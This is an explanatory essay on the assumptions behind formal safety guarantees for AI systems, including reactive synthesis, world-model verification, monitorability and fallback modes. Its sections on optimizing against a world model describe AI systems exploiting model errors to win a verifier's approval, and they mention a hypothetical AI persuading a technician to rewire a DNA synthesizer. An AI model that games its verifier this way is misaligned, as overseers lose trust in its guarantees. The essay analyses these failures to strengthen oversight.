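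Sometimes a system cannot meet its guarantees without blocking the environment. For such cases, Bloem and colleagues mention a weaker requirement called best effort. It allows a system to force the assumptions to fail after some finite beginning of a trace only if no other system that achieves the guarantees could keep them satisfiable at that point.

These remedies ensure that the assumptions can still be satisfied, but they don't account for how hard or how likely that is. This limitation matters more for people than for doors. A robot that leaves a person one narrow way out of a corner is non-conflicting, but the assumption still fails if the person doesn't find it.

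### Optimizing against a world model

A proof about an AI system can have the same loophole as reactive synthesis, where a system can meet its specification by making the environment assumptions false. Suppose a self-driving car's world model includes the rule that people always keep at least one meter away from a moving car, because everyone in the data did. The car drives slowly toward someone with her back to a wall. Eventually every possible next step would put her within a meter of the car, so the model allows none. A verifier that checks only the traces the model allows finds no collision and approves the car.

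Developers can avoid this form of the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to give an answer about what happens after any given output. If developers enforce this for every output in every situation, the model always has a next step, and they have to drop the rule about one meter. A probabilistic model meets this requirement automatically as long as the probabilities of all possible next steps add up to 1.

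An agent that plans with a learned model, as in model-based reinforcement learning, is more likely than chance to act on the model's errors. Wang and colleagues describe a robot near an obstacle that it can no longer see. If the model no longer represents the obstacle, it predicts a clear path, and the planner may choose that path because of that prediction.

The effect can be large. Suppose a delivery robot can choose among 1,000 routes through a warehouse, and its model is right about 990 of them. The other 10 lead through an aisle with forklifts. The model leaves out the forklifts, so it predicts that these 10 routes are safe and faster than all the others. A robot that chose a route at random would enter the aisle 1% of the time, but a robot that chooses the fastest route its model classifies as safe will enter it every time.

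Even errors with no pattern cause trouble. Suppose that all plans are equally good, and that the model's estimate for each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest estimate is then overestimated, on average, by this much:

| Number of plans compared | Average overestimate of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
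| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

More search increases the error, though fairly slowly under these assumptions. In the warehouse, where the errors are all in the same direction, ten bad routes were enough to mislead the robot completely. How much an actual AI system gains from errors in its model depends on what kind of errors they are, which has to be measured.

The bound P(Gua fails) ≤ δ + d from the probabilistic form of the guarantee remains valid, but d is hard to estimate because it measures how much the model differs from the real world while this particular AI system is operating. If developers estimate d from an earlier system that stayed in the main corridors, the estimate may be far too low for a system that has discovered the forklift aisle.

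Wang and colleagues distinguish systems that consult a world model while they act from systems that were only trained in one. The second kind can retain the model's biases after training ends. They add that a simulated evaluation is worth less if the evaluator isn't independent of the system it evaluates. If an AI system was trained in the same world model that the verifier uses, the verifier can't detect the model errors that the system has learned to rely on. Using separate models reduces this risk, unless both come from the same data.

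### Conditions that change with use

An AI system can also make its world model false without any optimization, because people respond to it. The car described earlier, which can only brake, has a proof that holds up to 9 km/h if nobody steps out at more than 2 meters per second. Suppose this assumption is true of a town when engineers test it and when the first such cars arrive. Children then notice that the cars stop reliably, and they make a game of running out in front of them. If they run at 5 meters per second, the assumption is false and the proof holds only up to 3.6 km/h.

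Dalrymple and colleagues raise a similar worry, that drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars. Both are plausible stories, not measurements, so we can't use them to estimate how often or how quickly this happens. They do suggest that checking each AI system separately may not be enough. One cautious car is unlikely to change how children behave, but thousands might, and the proof for each car treats the children's behavior as given.

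The definition by Aminof and colleagues suggests that a better model would be built from environment strategies. An environment strategy describes how the environment responds to everything the system has done so far, so the model could represent children who learn from watching the cars. To build it, engineers would need data on how people behave after years among such cars, which nobody has at first. They could instead allow for a wide range of responses, but this would require a lower speed limit.

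### When the system is only checked

The algorithm that produced the forklift's controller searched for a strategy that satisfies a formula, and stopping forever was one. It had no intent to trick anyone. Similarly, a search can select behavior that an AI system's world model evaluates incorrectly, even if the system isn't deceptive and doesn't represent the fact that it has a world model.

The parallel with synthesis is weaker for an AI system whose training never involved the verifier or the world model. A synthesis algorithm receives Ass → Gua as its objective, which it can satisfy either by making Gua true or by making Ass false. Such an AI system, trained for another purpose like delivering parcels quickly, has not been rewarded for making the assumptions false. It may even have a reason not to, since a robot that stands at a door forever to break an assumption delivers no parcels. It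 can still break an assumption by accident, but only through its ordinary behavior.

The pressure returns whenever the verifier's verdict influences which behavior is kept. If an AI system keeps proposing plans until the verifier accepts one, the accepted plan is the result of a search against the world model. Retraining a rejected system and submitting it again has a weaker version of the same effect. Two or three rounds of retraining select much less strongly than a million proposals, so developers could limit the number of attempts. They could also keep a second world model that isn't used in the search.

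Developers could also borrow the remedies from reactive synthesis and require proof that an AI system always leaves its assumptions satisfiable. Such a proof would cover only the ways of breaking the assumptions that the model describes. In the model of the robot and the door, the robot can stand in the way but can't damage the hinges. Similarly, if a model of the DNA synthesizer states that the machine makes only what the gatekeeper releases, it leaves out the possibility that an AI system persuades a technician to rewire the machine. The AI system would meet the requirement in that model, because nothing it can do there affects the wiring.

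## Written assumptions that are wrong and assumptions nobody wrote down

A technician who rewires the DNA synthesizer makes A1 false, the written assumption that the machine makes only what the gatekeeper has released. An inspector who reads A1 at least knows that the wiring matters. Suppose instead that a customer orders two short sequences from the approved list and joins them in his own laboratory into a dangerous virus. All three written assumptions still hold, because the machine made only what the gatekeeper released, the stored list was up to date, and neither sequence was harmful by itself. The proof also needs the assumption that harm can come only from a single sequence as the machine made it, but this assumption does not appear in any formula.

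A wrong assumption is a formula in Ass that the real environment violates. Ass is then false on the trace, so Ass → Gua holds whether or not Gua does, and the proof doesn't guarantee Gua. A hidden assumption is a condition that appears in no formula but must hold for the proof to apply to the world. When it fails, Ass and Gua can both be true on the trace even though the designer doesn't get what she wanted. For example, if the wire that carries g1 breaks, the arbiter keeps raising g1 and every formula holds, but client 1 never gets the resource.

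### Where hidden assumptions sit in synthesis

A trace contains only signals that are true or false at numbered steps. A real circuit has voltages, delays and moving parts, so somebody has to decide which physical events count as "r1 is true at step 3". Many hidden assumptions come from this translation:

| What synthesis takes for granted | How it can fail for the arbiter |
|---|---|
| Synchronous steps: signals change only from one step to the next | Client 1 raises and lowers r1 between two steps, so its request never appears on the trace |
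| Perfect sensing: an input signal always matches the fact it stands for | The access signal a sticks high, and the arbiter gives grants while access is closed |
| Outputs always take effect | The wire for g1 breaks |
| A fixed vocabulary: the signals cover everything that matters | A third device uses the resource without asking, and collides with client 1 |

The order in which a system writes its outputs and reads its inputs is also an assumption, because it determined whether one of the assumptions about cancellations was sufficient.

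The Lego forklift that Maoz and Ringert built shows how much can depend on the length of a step. It stopped permanently because its sensor still detected the station one step after it started driving forward. How far a forklift moves in one step depends on how often the program runs and how fast the motors turn, and neither of the two written assumptions about the station accounts for that distance. With longer steps, the forklift would probably have left the station before the next reading, and people might not have noticed that the controller could block its own environment.

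A designer can often write down a hidden assumption by adding a signal. She could use g1 for the arbiter's command and has1 for client 1 having the resource, and then assume G(g1 → has1). The assumption that the wire works is now in the specification, where someone can check it. But each added signal can double the number of states in the synthesis game, so she has a reason to add few of them.

Without the added signal she can't repair the specification at all. Cavezza and Alrajeh (2016), in *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement*, define LTL in the usual way, over a finite set V of variables. Suppose that two real runs w and w′ differ only in something outside V, such as whether the customer joins his two sequences. Both runs then produce the same trace, so for every formula φ over V,

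w satisfies φ exactly when w′ satisfies φ.

An event cannot violate any formula if the specification has no variable for it. If a harmful run and a harmless run differ only in that event, any assumption over the specification's variables V that excludes the harmful run also excludes the harmless one.

Automatic repair has the same limit. Cavezza and Alrajeh start from an unrealizable specification and compute new assumptions using Craig interpolation. If two formulas A and B contradict each other, a Craig interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only variables that A and B share. Here A describes the existing assumptions and the counter-strategy, B describes the guarantees that the counter-strategy defeats, and the negation of the interpolant becomes a candidate assumption. Unlike the method of Alur and colleagues, this one doesn't need a user to select the variables,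 but they all still come from the existing specification. It might well generate the assumption that a cancel signal goes low infinitely often, but it couldn't generate one that customers don't join molecules. Cavezza and Alrajeh say specifications are often imprecise because people imagine an environment that always behaves as expected, and their program can correct this only for behavior that the existing variables can describe.

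### Domain knowledge and the Warsaw landing

Software engineers have long dealt with this problem outside synthesis. *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*, by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson (1997), is an influential account of it. Zave and Jackson call the relevant part of the real world the environment and the computer-based product the machine. In the summary on the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page, a designation is an informal description of what a basic formal term means in the environment. An example is "r1 is true when client 1 is asking for the resource." No verifier can check a designation, because it is informal. The hidden assumptions about sensing and outputs are mostly claims that such designations are accurate.

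In Zave and Jackson's account, a requirement R is about the environment, a specification S is about what the machine does where it meets the environment, and domain knowledge W connects the two:

S, W ⊢ R

That is, R has to follow from S and W together. If we take W as Ass and R as Gua, a machine that satisfies S has a conditional guarantee in the sense used so far. Zave describes the paper's lesson as that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

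Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* describes disastrous failures in which the hardware works and the software satisfies its specification. It attributes them to errors in the requirements, including ones that come from faulty approximations to the environment. One example is Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a wet runway while landing at Warsaw in 1993 and hit an embankment, killing one crew member and one passenger.

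To stop, the aircraft used spoilers (panels that reduce the lift of the wings), thrust reversers on the engines, and wheel brakes. Spoilers and reversers at full power are dangerous in the air, so they should work only after landing. But a computer can't observe a landing directly. The A320 inferred it from the shock absorbers in the landing gear, which the aircraft's weight compresses. If left and right mean that the shock absorber on that side is compressed, the domain knowledge is roughly

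G(landed ↔ (left ∧ right))

The *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* give these figures:

| Event | Distance along the runway | Ground speed |
|---|---|---|
| The right landing gear touches the runway | 770 m | 315 km/h |
| The left landing gear touches, and spoilers and reversers start | 1,525 m | 285 km/h |
| The aircraft leaves the runway | 2,800 m | 133 km/h |

Nine seconds passed between the first two events. The pilot was already trying to brake. But the wheel brakes worked only once the wheels were turning at a speed equivalent to 133 km/h, which happened about four seconds after the left gear touched down.

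The formula needs to hold in both directions. If compressed shock absorbers always mean that the aircraft has landed, the spoilers and reversers can't start in the air. If landing always compresses both shock absorbers, the spoilers and reversers are available when the pilot needs them. Only the second direction failed at Warsaw. "Landed" is also vague when an aircraft has one wheel on the ground, and Zave and Jackson warned against this kind of vagueness, according to the survey *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025).

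The conditions that made the assumption false also made braking more urgent. The tower had warned of sudden changes in the wind, so the crew added 20 knots to their approach speed, as the manual recommended. The extra speed gave the wings more lift, which kept weight off the landing gear. They had also banked the aircraft against the crosswind, so one side touched first. The storm that brought the wind had also covered the runway with water. Someone who estimated the formula's reliability from ordinary landings on dry runways would have found it nearly perfect.

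The braking logic was only part of the cause. The investigators also mention a tailwind above the permitted limit, worn tires, water under the wheels, and the crew's failure to abandon the landing. They calculated that at that speed and with that much water, the aircraft needed more runway than it had. We therefore can't conclude that different logic would have prevented the accident. The aircraft's software was also not synthesized, so the case is evidence about domain knowledge in general.

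Whether the engineers wrote the assumption down depends on how they defined "landed" in the specification. If "landed" was a separate signal, they needed the formula above to connect it to the shock absorbers, and that formula was wrong. If "landed" was just a name for two compressed shock absorbers, they made the same assumption without writing it down.

### Bugs around verified programs

Proofs of real software provide more direct evidence. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each lets several servers keep copies of the same data, and each comes with a machine-checked proof. The researchers read the code, tested it on unreliable networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

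| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the verified program and the operating system | 11 | A server crashes if a client's request arrives in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | After a crash in the prover, a build tool reports that any program is correct |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a client program can never fail |
| The protocols by which servers coordinate | 0 | |

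Some of these bugs came from assumptions that the developers had written down. Chapar's proof assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. When the researchers duplicated one message, an old update overwrote a newer one, and a client could read a reply without being able to read the request it answered. Chapar's developers responded that the guarantee holds if the communication properties in their formal description hold. This is correct, because the guarantee is conditional, but the users of those servers would still get wrong data.

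Verdi had a bug that no written assumption covered. The leading server crashed when another server came back online after missing more than 500,000 requests. To build a list of the missing requests, the leading server ran a function generated from verified code. The function called itself once for each entry and ran out of stack memory. The proof covered the contents of the list but not the memory needed to build it. To state the assumption that there was enough memory, Verdi's developers would first have needed a way to describe memory in their proof.

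Verdi also made unjustified assumptions about the size of messages. IronFleet's developers had proved that their messages always fit into one network packet, so such an assumption can be proved. Fonseca and colleagues found no shim-layer bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three systems. But its specification didn't require a repeated request to take effect only once. The researchers changed seven lines to turn off the code that removes duplicates, and the program still passed verification. The developers confirmed the omission but disagreed that it was a bug.

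These results are also good evidence for proofs. The researchers spent more than eight months searching specifically for protocol bugs and found none, while users of four comparable unverified systems reported 12 in one year. The 16 bugs they did find were in shim layers, specifications and auxiliary tools, which typically had only a few hundred lines. A testing toolkit the researchers built for these components detects 13 of the 16. But three research prototypes are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on the programs and their specifications, so they may have missed bugs in other things the proofs depend on, such as the operating system.

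*Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026), a paper on a well-known coordination protocol, places the bugs from Fonseca and colleagues' study in the formal specifications and proofs, not in the original descriptions of the protocols. It is right that the bugs weren't in the original descriptions, but by Fonseca and colleagues' count most of them were in ordinary code that the proofs didn't cover.

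Two other verification projects found similar mismatches. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports bugs in specifications that engineers had already used to verify a program. In one case, an error in the specification was hidden by a faulty stub, a simplified stand-in for a function that the program calls. A stub is in effect a very small world model, and this one stood in for code that the engineers could have read. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024), engineers wrote a formal specification of a distributed system and compared it with recorded runs of the real program. The comparison exposed bugs that were only in the program and errors that were only in the specification. Checking the specification alone could not have found these discrepancies.

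### The same gaps in world models

Any strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model makes these beliefs explicit. This is true of the beliefs somebody writes into the model, but what the model leaves out is also an assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a model to be incomplete, as long as it has enough detail for the safety specification and the intended use. To judge how much detail is enough, the modeler already has to know how harm could happen. A modeler who never thought of customers joining DNA sequences would consider a model of the synthesizer complete.

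When a world model is learned, fewer of its assumptions are explicit. Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator may come with stated conditions under which it is valid, whereas a learned simulator carries assumptions about its data and how well it generalizes. The form of the model also affects what an auditor can see. If a model compresses observations into a list of numbers, an auditor may be unable to tell whether information about a hazard was kept. Models that generate video are easier to inspect, but realistic images can conceal wrong physics. Models that track individual objects make positions explicit but may miss objects that are rare or out of sight.

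Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a way to write down a condition about physical laws that would otherwise stay hidden. They think today's best theories are completely accurate in certain domains, so they would add to the specification that the AI system must never take its surroundings outside those domains. Aircraft operating limits have a similar purpose. At Warsaw, the crew landed even though the tailwind was above the limit. An AI system could follow such a rule more strictly than a tired crew, but it would still need a correct measurement of the wind.

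People are harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behavior that is both highly accurate and understandable, and remark that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose instead to model a range of possible behaviors for each person. This doesn't require accurate prediction, but it still requires a vocabulary for describing behavior. A model that describes pedestrians by position and speed can allow every possible way of walking and still leave out someone who throws a bottle at the car's camera.

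An assumption can also be true when the modeler writes it and become false later. In machine learning, this is an instance of distributional shift, a change in the kinds of situations a system encounters. Dalrymple and colleagues say we should assume it will happen, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. This is one reason they want to be able to audit or monitor a world model during operation.

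### What the error bound needs

A guarantee could allow for all these errors if someone knew how often they occur. Dalrymple and colleagues' bound (1 − ε)^n does this with a single number, ε, the largest probability that the model goes wrong at any one step if it has been right until then. For a run of n = 10,000 steps it gives:

| ε | Probability that the specification holds is at least |
|---|---|
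| 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.37 |
| 0.00001 | 0.90 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 |

A robot that makes ten decisions per second completes 10,000 steps in about 17 minutes. Keeping the bound at 0.99 for a year of continuous operation would require an ε of about three in a hundred billion.

These are lower bounds, and the real probability may be much higher, since many model errors do no harm. Errors also tend to come in clusters. At Warsaw the assumption about the shock absorbers failed once and stayed false for nine seconds. Suppose a model is wrong at one step in 10,000, but always for 100 steps in a row. A new cluster then begins about once in a million steps, and the bound for a run that starts outside a cluster is 0.99 instead of 0.37.

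If the model gives probabilities, a single step can't show that it is wrong. But a similar argument works if, whatever has happened so far, the model's probability for any event at the next step is within ε of the real one. The earlier bound δ + d then holds with d at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

Engineers could estimate ε by testing. If they compare the model with reality over N independent steps and find no error, they can be 95% confident that ε is at most about 3/N. Showing that ε is at most 0.000001 therefore takes about 3 million steps without an error. They could instead test the AI system directly. To be 95% confident that at most 1% of runs violate the specification, they need about 300 runs without a violation. At 10,000 steps each, that is also 3 million steps. So if ε comes only from tests like these, the proof saves no testing, and the model test is harder to pass because even harmless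 errors count as failures.

Engineers can reuse a tested model to check several specifications and several AI systems, as long as the systems all operate in situations like the tested ones. Physical knowledge can also justify a smaller ε than any practical test could, for example when a model assumes only that pedestrians cannot run faster than the fastest sprinter.

Bayesian methods are another possible source, because they give each theory of the world a probability, and ε could include the probability of the theories under which the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that with more computation, the approximate probabilities should approach the exact values of P(T | D). However, these values add up to 1 over the theories in the program's collection. If none of those theories has a variable for stack memory, the possibility that the memory runs out gets no probability.

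Wherever ε comes from, it has to hold in the situations that the AI system itself reaches, but test data come from whichever system or person was in control during the test. If the new AI system gets into some situations up to κ times as often as they occurred in the test, its ε can be up to κ times as large as the tested one. With κ = 100, an ε of 0.000001 becomes 0.0001, and the bound for 10,000 steps falls from 0.99 to 0.37. No finite κ exists for a situation that never occurred in the test. An AI system that searches for plans its model rates highly may tend to reach such situations, as the last section explained.

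Drift has a similar effect even if the AI system's behavior never changes. If ε starts at 0.000001 and doubles every 1,000 steps, the bound after 10,000 steps is about 0.36, slightly lower than if ε had been 0.0001 throughout. Using the value of ε measured at the start of the run would have given a bound of 0.99.

Hidden assumptions may not show up in ε, because engineers can only count errors in the quantities they compare. A model of the DNA synthesizer could correctly predict every molecule the machine makes. The measured ε would then be zero and the bound would be 1 for every n, but the customer could still join his two sequences.

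## Whether a failed assumption is noticed, and what the system does next

When the customer joins his two sequences, neither the gatekeeper nor the synthesis machine raises an alarm, because neither can observe his laboratory. An assumption can also fail unnoticed when every relevant signal is observable. If the arbiter's access signal has been low for a week, nobody can tell from the signals so far whether the assumption GF a has failed or access will reopen tomorrow.

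Checking the proved formula, Ass → Gua, while the synthesized controller runs won't reveal a failed assumption either. If Ass is the assumption that clients 1 and 2 never make requests at the same moment, the first simultaneous request makes the implication true for good. A program checking the formula would therefore report permanent success at exactly the step where the proof stops guaranteeing Gua. To detect the failure, engineers have to check Ass by itself.

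### What a finite run can settle

A monitor is a program that checks a formula during a run. At any step it has seen only a finite beginning of the trace. It can give a verdict if every possible continuation satisfies the formula, or if every possible continuation violates it. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) states the classic definition, which goes back to Pnueli and Zaks, under which a formula φ is monitorable if every finite beginning of a trace has some finite extension that settles whether φ holds. This means that a verdict remains possible throughout the run.

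Three assumptions about the arbiter's environment show the possible cases:

| Assumption | What a monitor can report | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|
| G(¬r1 ∨ ¬r2): the clients never make requests at the same time | A violation, at the first simultaneous request | Yes |
| F r1: client 1 makes a request at some point | Satisfaction, at the first request, but never a violation | Yes |
| GF a: access is open infinitely often | Nothing | No |

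Whether GF a holds can never be determined from a finite observation. After any finite beginning of a run, the formula holds if access stays open from then on and fails if access stays closed.

*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, proves that all safety properties are monitorable. After any finite beginning, either every continuation satisfies the property, and the monitor can already report this, or some continuation violates it. By the definition of a safety property, that violation shows after finitely many steps, so there is a finite extension after which the monitor can report it. The same argument, with satisfaction and violation swapped, covers properties like F r1, whose satisfaction always shows after finitely many steps. Many liveness properties are not monitorable. The standard example in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) is that every request eventually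 gets an answer, which designers assume whenever one component relies on another to respond.

For someone who wants to hear about failed assumptions, "monitorable" promises less than it seems to. F r1 is monitorable although no monitor can ever report that it has failed. Worse, the combined assumption

G(¬r1 ∨ ¬r2) ∧ GF a

is monitorable too. A simultaneous request could still come after any finite beginning, and it would settle the whole formula. But if access closes for good and the clients never collide, the monitor stays silent forever. A designer who asks only whether Ass as a whole is monitorable can get a yes that tells her nothing about GF a.

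The definition also excludes some formulas that are worth checking, such as a ∧ GF a, which says that access is open at step 0 and infinitely often after that. A monitor reports a violation immediately if access is closed at step 0, but otherwise it can never reach a verdict, so the formula isn't monitorable. Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, note that people usually discard such properties for this reason, and show how to check them partially. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) compares several definitions and suggests as a minimum that a monitor reach a verdict on at least one finite run. An engineer who wants every failure of an assumption to show in finite time needs a much stronger condition, which is by definition that the assumption is a safety property.

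The designer can often make violations of an assumption detectable by adding a deadline. If she assumes that access never stays closed for more than 100 steps in a row, a monitor can report a violation at the 101st closed step. The new assumption implies GF a, so the old proof still works. It also ensures that an arbiter that serves the clients alternately answers every request within about 200 steps.

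But the assumption is also stronger, so it fails more often. If maintenance closes access for 150 steps, the monitor raises an alarm even though access later reopens and every client gets a grant. A limit of 10,000 steps would avoid this alarm, but a client could then wait 10,000 steps before anyone learned that access had closed for good. To choose the limit, she needs to know how the real resource behaves.

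### Signals that nobody observes

All of this takes for granted that the monitor sees every signal in the formula. For the gatekeeper of the DNA synthesizer, it may not:

| Assumption | What someone would have to observe |
|---|---|
| A1: the machine makes only what the gatekeeper has released | The molecules that actually come out of the machine |
| A2: the stored copy always matches the approved list | The regulator's current list, at every step |
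| A3: no approved sequence is harmful | Effects on people, possibly years later |

A1 is a safety property, so in principle every violation shows at a definite step. But suppose the gatekeeper observes only the orders and its own releases. If a technician rewires the machine and it makes a virus, the gatekeeper's record is the same as if the machine had stood idle. A monitor that reads this record must give the same verdict in both cases, so it can never report the violation. An independent sensor on the machine's output would solve this, but it would add the assumption that the sensor works.

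If the gatekeeper compares its copy with the regulator's list once a day, it can detect a failure of A2 up to a day late.

### Checking assumptions during operation

Engineers often can't test an assumption about the environment before they install a component, because they don't yet know what it will run with. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) therefore prove the component's guarantees under its assumptions before deployment, then use a monitor to check whether the actual environment satisfies those assumptions once the component is deployed. The monitor is usually code added to the component itself.

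The monitor checks the component's inputs after they pass through a software library, which may change their format. An alarm might therefore result from the library's conversion instead of a real violation. Sokolsky and colleagues add a second proof before deployment, that an alarm from the monitor does correspond to a violated assumption. This proof needs an accurate description of the library. Most of the bugs in the verified servers that Fonseca and colleagues tested were in this kind of connecting code.

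A designer can also choose assumptions that are easy to monitor. Seshia (2019), *Introspective Environment Modeling*, describes an algorithm that examines the system and computes assumptions that are sufficient for correct operation and that a monitor can check efficiently at run time. Seshia, who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, addresses autonomous systems whose surroundings are too complex to model by hand, where even the set of objects the system will meet can be hard to predict. The paper solves a simplified version of the problem, for planning with temporal logic.

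The second requirement changes which assumption looks best. For the circuit with requests and cancellations, GF ¬cancel was preferable to G ¬cancel because it demanded less of the environment, but no monitor can detect when GF ¬cancel fails. A designer who follows Seshia might choose something in between, for example that cancel never stays high for more than 50 steps. This assumption is sufficient, and although it is less likely to be true than GF ¬cancel, a monitor can detect its failure with a simple counter.

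A scheme by Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014) adds no assumption about the environment. As Bloem and colleagues describe it, the designer starts from an unrealizable specification, and the tool computes a counter-strategy that the environment could use to defeat the system. During operation, the controller tracks whether the environment is following this counter-strategy. If it isn't, the controller can continue alone, even though it would lose against a perfectly hostile environment. If it is, the controller calls a human operator while still a minimum number of steps away from any state in which a failure threatens.

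The minimum warning time has to be long enough for the operator to take over. If a driver needs five seconds to take over a car whose controller takes ten steps per second, the controller has to call at least 50 steps ahead. That is feasible when the car can see a blocked road from a distance. But someone who stands one meter from the car's path and steps out at 2 meters per second reaches it in half a second, or five steps. To give 50 steps of warning, the controller would have to call the driver whenever it approached a pedestrian, and nearly all of those calls would be unnecessary. The scheme is supposed to avoid both late and unnecessary calls, but no minimum warning time avoids both in this case.

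Monitoring is harder still when a world model gives probabilities. Suppose a model predicts that a pedestrian steps out in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the true rate is one in 1,000. One person stepping out doesn't show that the model is wrong, because the model allows for it. If the monitor raises an alarm when at least two people step out in 3,000 encounters, the chance of a false alarm is about 4% when the model is right. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the monitor has about an 80% chance of detecting the error, but on average three people will have stepped out in those 3,000 encounters. For rare and very harmful events, the harm itself may be the first good evidence that the model is wrong.

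A verifier can react to a lack of evidence before anything goes wrong. Delgrange wants it to track how far the agent is from violating its specification, given the uncertainty in the model. When this margin falls below a threshold, the verifier could reject changes to the agent's behavior or request more data. In his warehouse example, it should mark the shortcut as uncertified because the robot has rarely been there, without waiting for a forklift to appear. This requires a good estimate of where the model is unreliable.

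### Four goals for a controller

Once the assumption has failed, the proof doesn't restrict what the controller does next, and a synthesis tool may have used that freedom. In Bloem and colleagues' main example, a flight control system has to work correctly as long as no more than 100 planes arrive at once. If a 101st plane arrives, a tool that follows the specification strictly may have treated it as already satisfied, and the system may stop serving any plane at all. It would be far better to make the 101st plane wait or to respond a little more slowly to every plane. If the system has the resources to handle these particular 101 planes, it should serve them as usual.

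They list four goals for a desirable system:

- Be correct: satisfy the guarantees if the environment satisfies the assumptions.
- Don't be lazy: satisfy the guarantees as well as possible in as many situations as possible, even when the assumptions fail.
- Never give up: if the environment could prevent success, still try to succeed when it doesn't.
- Cooperate: where possible, allow or help the environment to satisfy the assumptions.

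Their payoff tables show how three views of a desirable system rank the possible outcomes. Only the order within each column matters:

| Outcome | Standard synthesis | Error-resilient synthesis | Cooperative view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ass holds, Gua holds | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ass fails, Gua holds | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Ass fails, Gua fails | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ass holds, Gua fails | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Standard synthesis rewards only correctness. The error-resilient payoffs give a system a reason to serve 101 planes if it can, because they rank satisfying the guarantees above being excused from them. The cooperative payoffs also swap the two lowest-ranked outcomes. For example, a robot that blocks a door forever so that it needn't patrol makes both Ass and Gua fail. Standard synthesis treats this outcome as fully acceptable, while the cooperative payoffs rank it lowest. "Never give up" has no payoff table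 because it concerns how a system should act when it can't force the preferred outcome.

A second example shows laziness step by step. Suppose an arbiter has to answer each request in the same step and never give two grants at once. No arbiter can do this if both clients make requests together, so the designer assumes that they never do. At step 1 they do it anyway:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
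| Requests | r1 | r1, r2 | r2 | r1 |
| Grants from a lazy arbiter | g1 | none | none | none |
| Grants from a better arbiter | g1 | g1 | g2 | g1 |

Both arbiters satisfy Ass → Gua, and a synthesis tool that also aims for a small circuit may well produce the lazy one. The assumption and the better arbiter's guarantee each failed at one step, while the lazy arbiter has already violated its guarantee three times. Robust synthesis compares these counts and looks for a system in which a few assumption failures lead to only a few guarantee failures.

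Counting steps works only for safety properties, because a liveness property is not violated at any particular step. Some methods for robust synthesis therefore tolerate violated safety assumptions but treat the liveness assumptions as always true. These methods require that if a safety assumption fails at only finitely many steps, the safety guarantees also fail at only finitely many. Any violation could be the last, so the system has to keep behaving well after each one.

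Other methods extend the proof to cover some failures. A k-resilient system satisfies its guarantees if the safety assumptions fail at most k times between failure-free periods that are long enough for it to recover. A synthesis tool can also add recovery transitions to a finished controller, so that it can continue after certain violations and still meet its guarantees if the environment returns to normal. After failures that these methods don't cover, the system can still stop working toward its guarantees.

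Robust methods typically prepare for the worst that the environment can do, which can make them a poor guide to ordinary conditions. The flight control system may be able to handle many more than 100 planes unless they all signal an emergency at once, and a system that never gives up would try to handle them. A simpler example is the specification GF(o ∧ X i), which requires that infinitely often the system raise its output o and the environment raise the input i one step later. The system can't force this, since the environment may keep i low forever. But if the system keeps raising o, the specification can still be met with the environment's cooperation, whereas keeping o low forever makes failure certain.

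One strategy dominates another if it succeeds in every case where the other does and in at least one more. A sensible system uses a strategy that no other dominates. For a single system with an LTL specification, a tool can look for a strategy that succeeds in every environment where any other strategy would, though for some specifications none exists. This search is no harder in the worst case than ordinary synthesis. If the specification is realizable, such a strategy satisfies it in every environment.

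A controller that tries regardless also doesn't need to detect that an assumption has failed, which matters when failures are hard to see. An arbiter that grants requests whenever access is open will do so whether or not GF a is true. A controller that switches modes when an assumption fails needs a monitor, and no monitor can determine when to switch for a liveness assumption.

In 2014, Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches and found none that met all four goals. Calling a human, for example, counts as not giving up, but they rate it as only partially correct and as meeting neither of the other two goals. Later work on controllers that leave the environment able to satisfy its assumptions has made progress on the goal of cooperation.

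### Fallback modes for guaranteed safe AI

An AI system that developers trained for some other purpose is unlikely to be lazy in this sense. Its training didn't make its task conditional on an assumption, so when an assumption behind the guarantee fails, the system will probably carry on as usual, but without the guarantee. Whether that is harmless depends on the system and the situation. Rather than rely on it, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the AI system at run time for signs that the world model is inaccurate and disabling the system if any appear.

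Disabling is reasonable where doing nothing is safe. If the gatekeeper finds that its copy of the approved list is out of date, it can refuse all orders until someone updates the copy. But if A1 has failed and the machine is making sequences without permission, refusing orders won't stop it, and somebody has to cut its power. The right response depends on which assumption failed, so a general sign that something is wrong with the model may not be enough to choose one.

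In other cases, switching off is itself dangerous. A flight controller that shut down when the 101st plane appeared would be another lazy system. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about a self-driving car, and say that such systems need a trustworthy backup that can bring them to a safe state. The car's backup has a smaller specification and weaker assumptions, and may have several levels. This is a version of "don't be lazy" in which the designers decide in advance which guarantees the system should keep when it can't keep them all.

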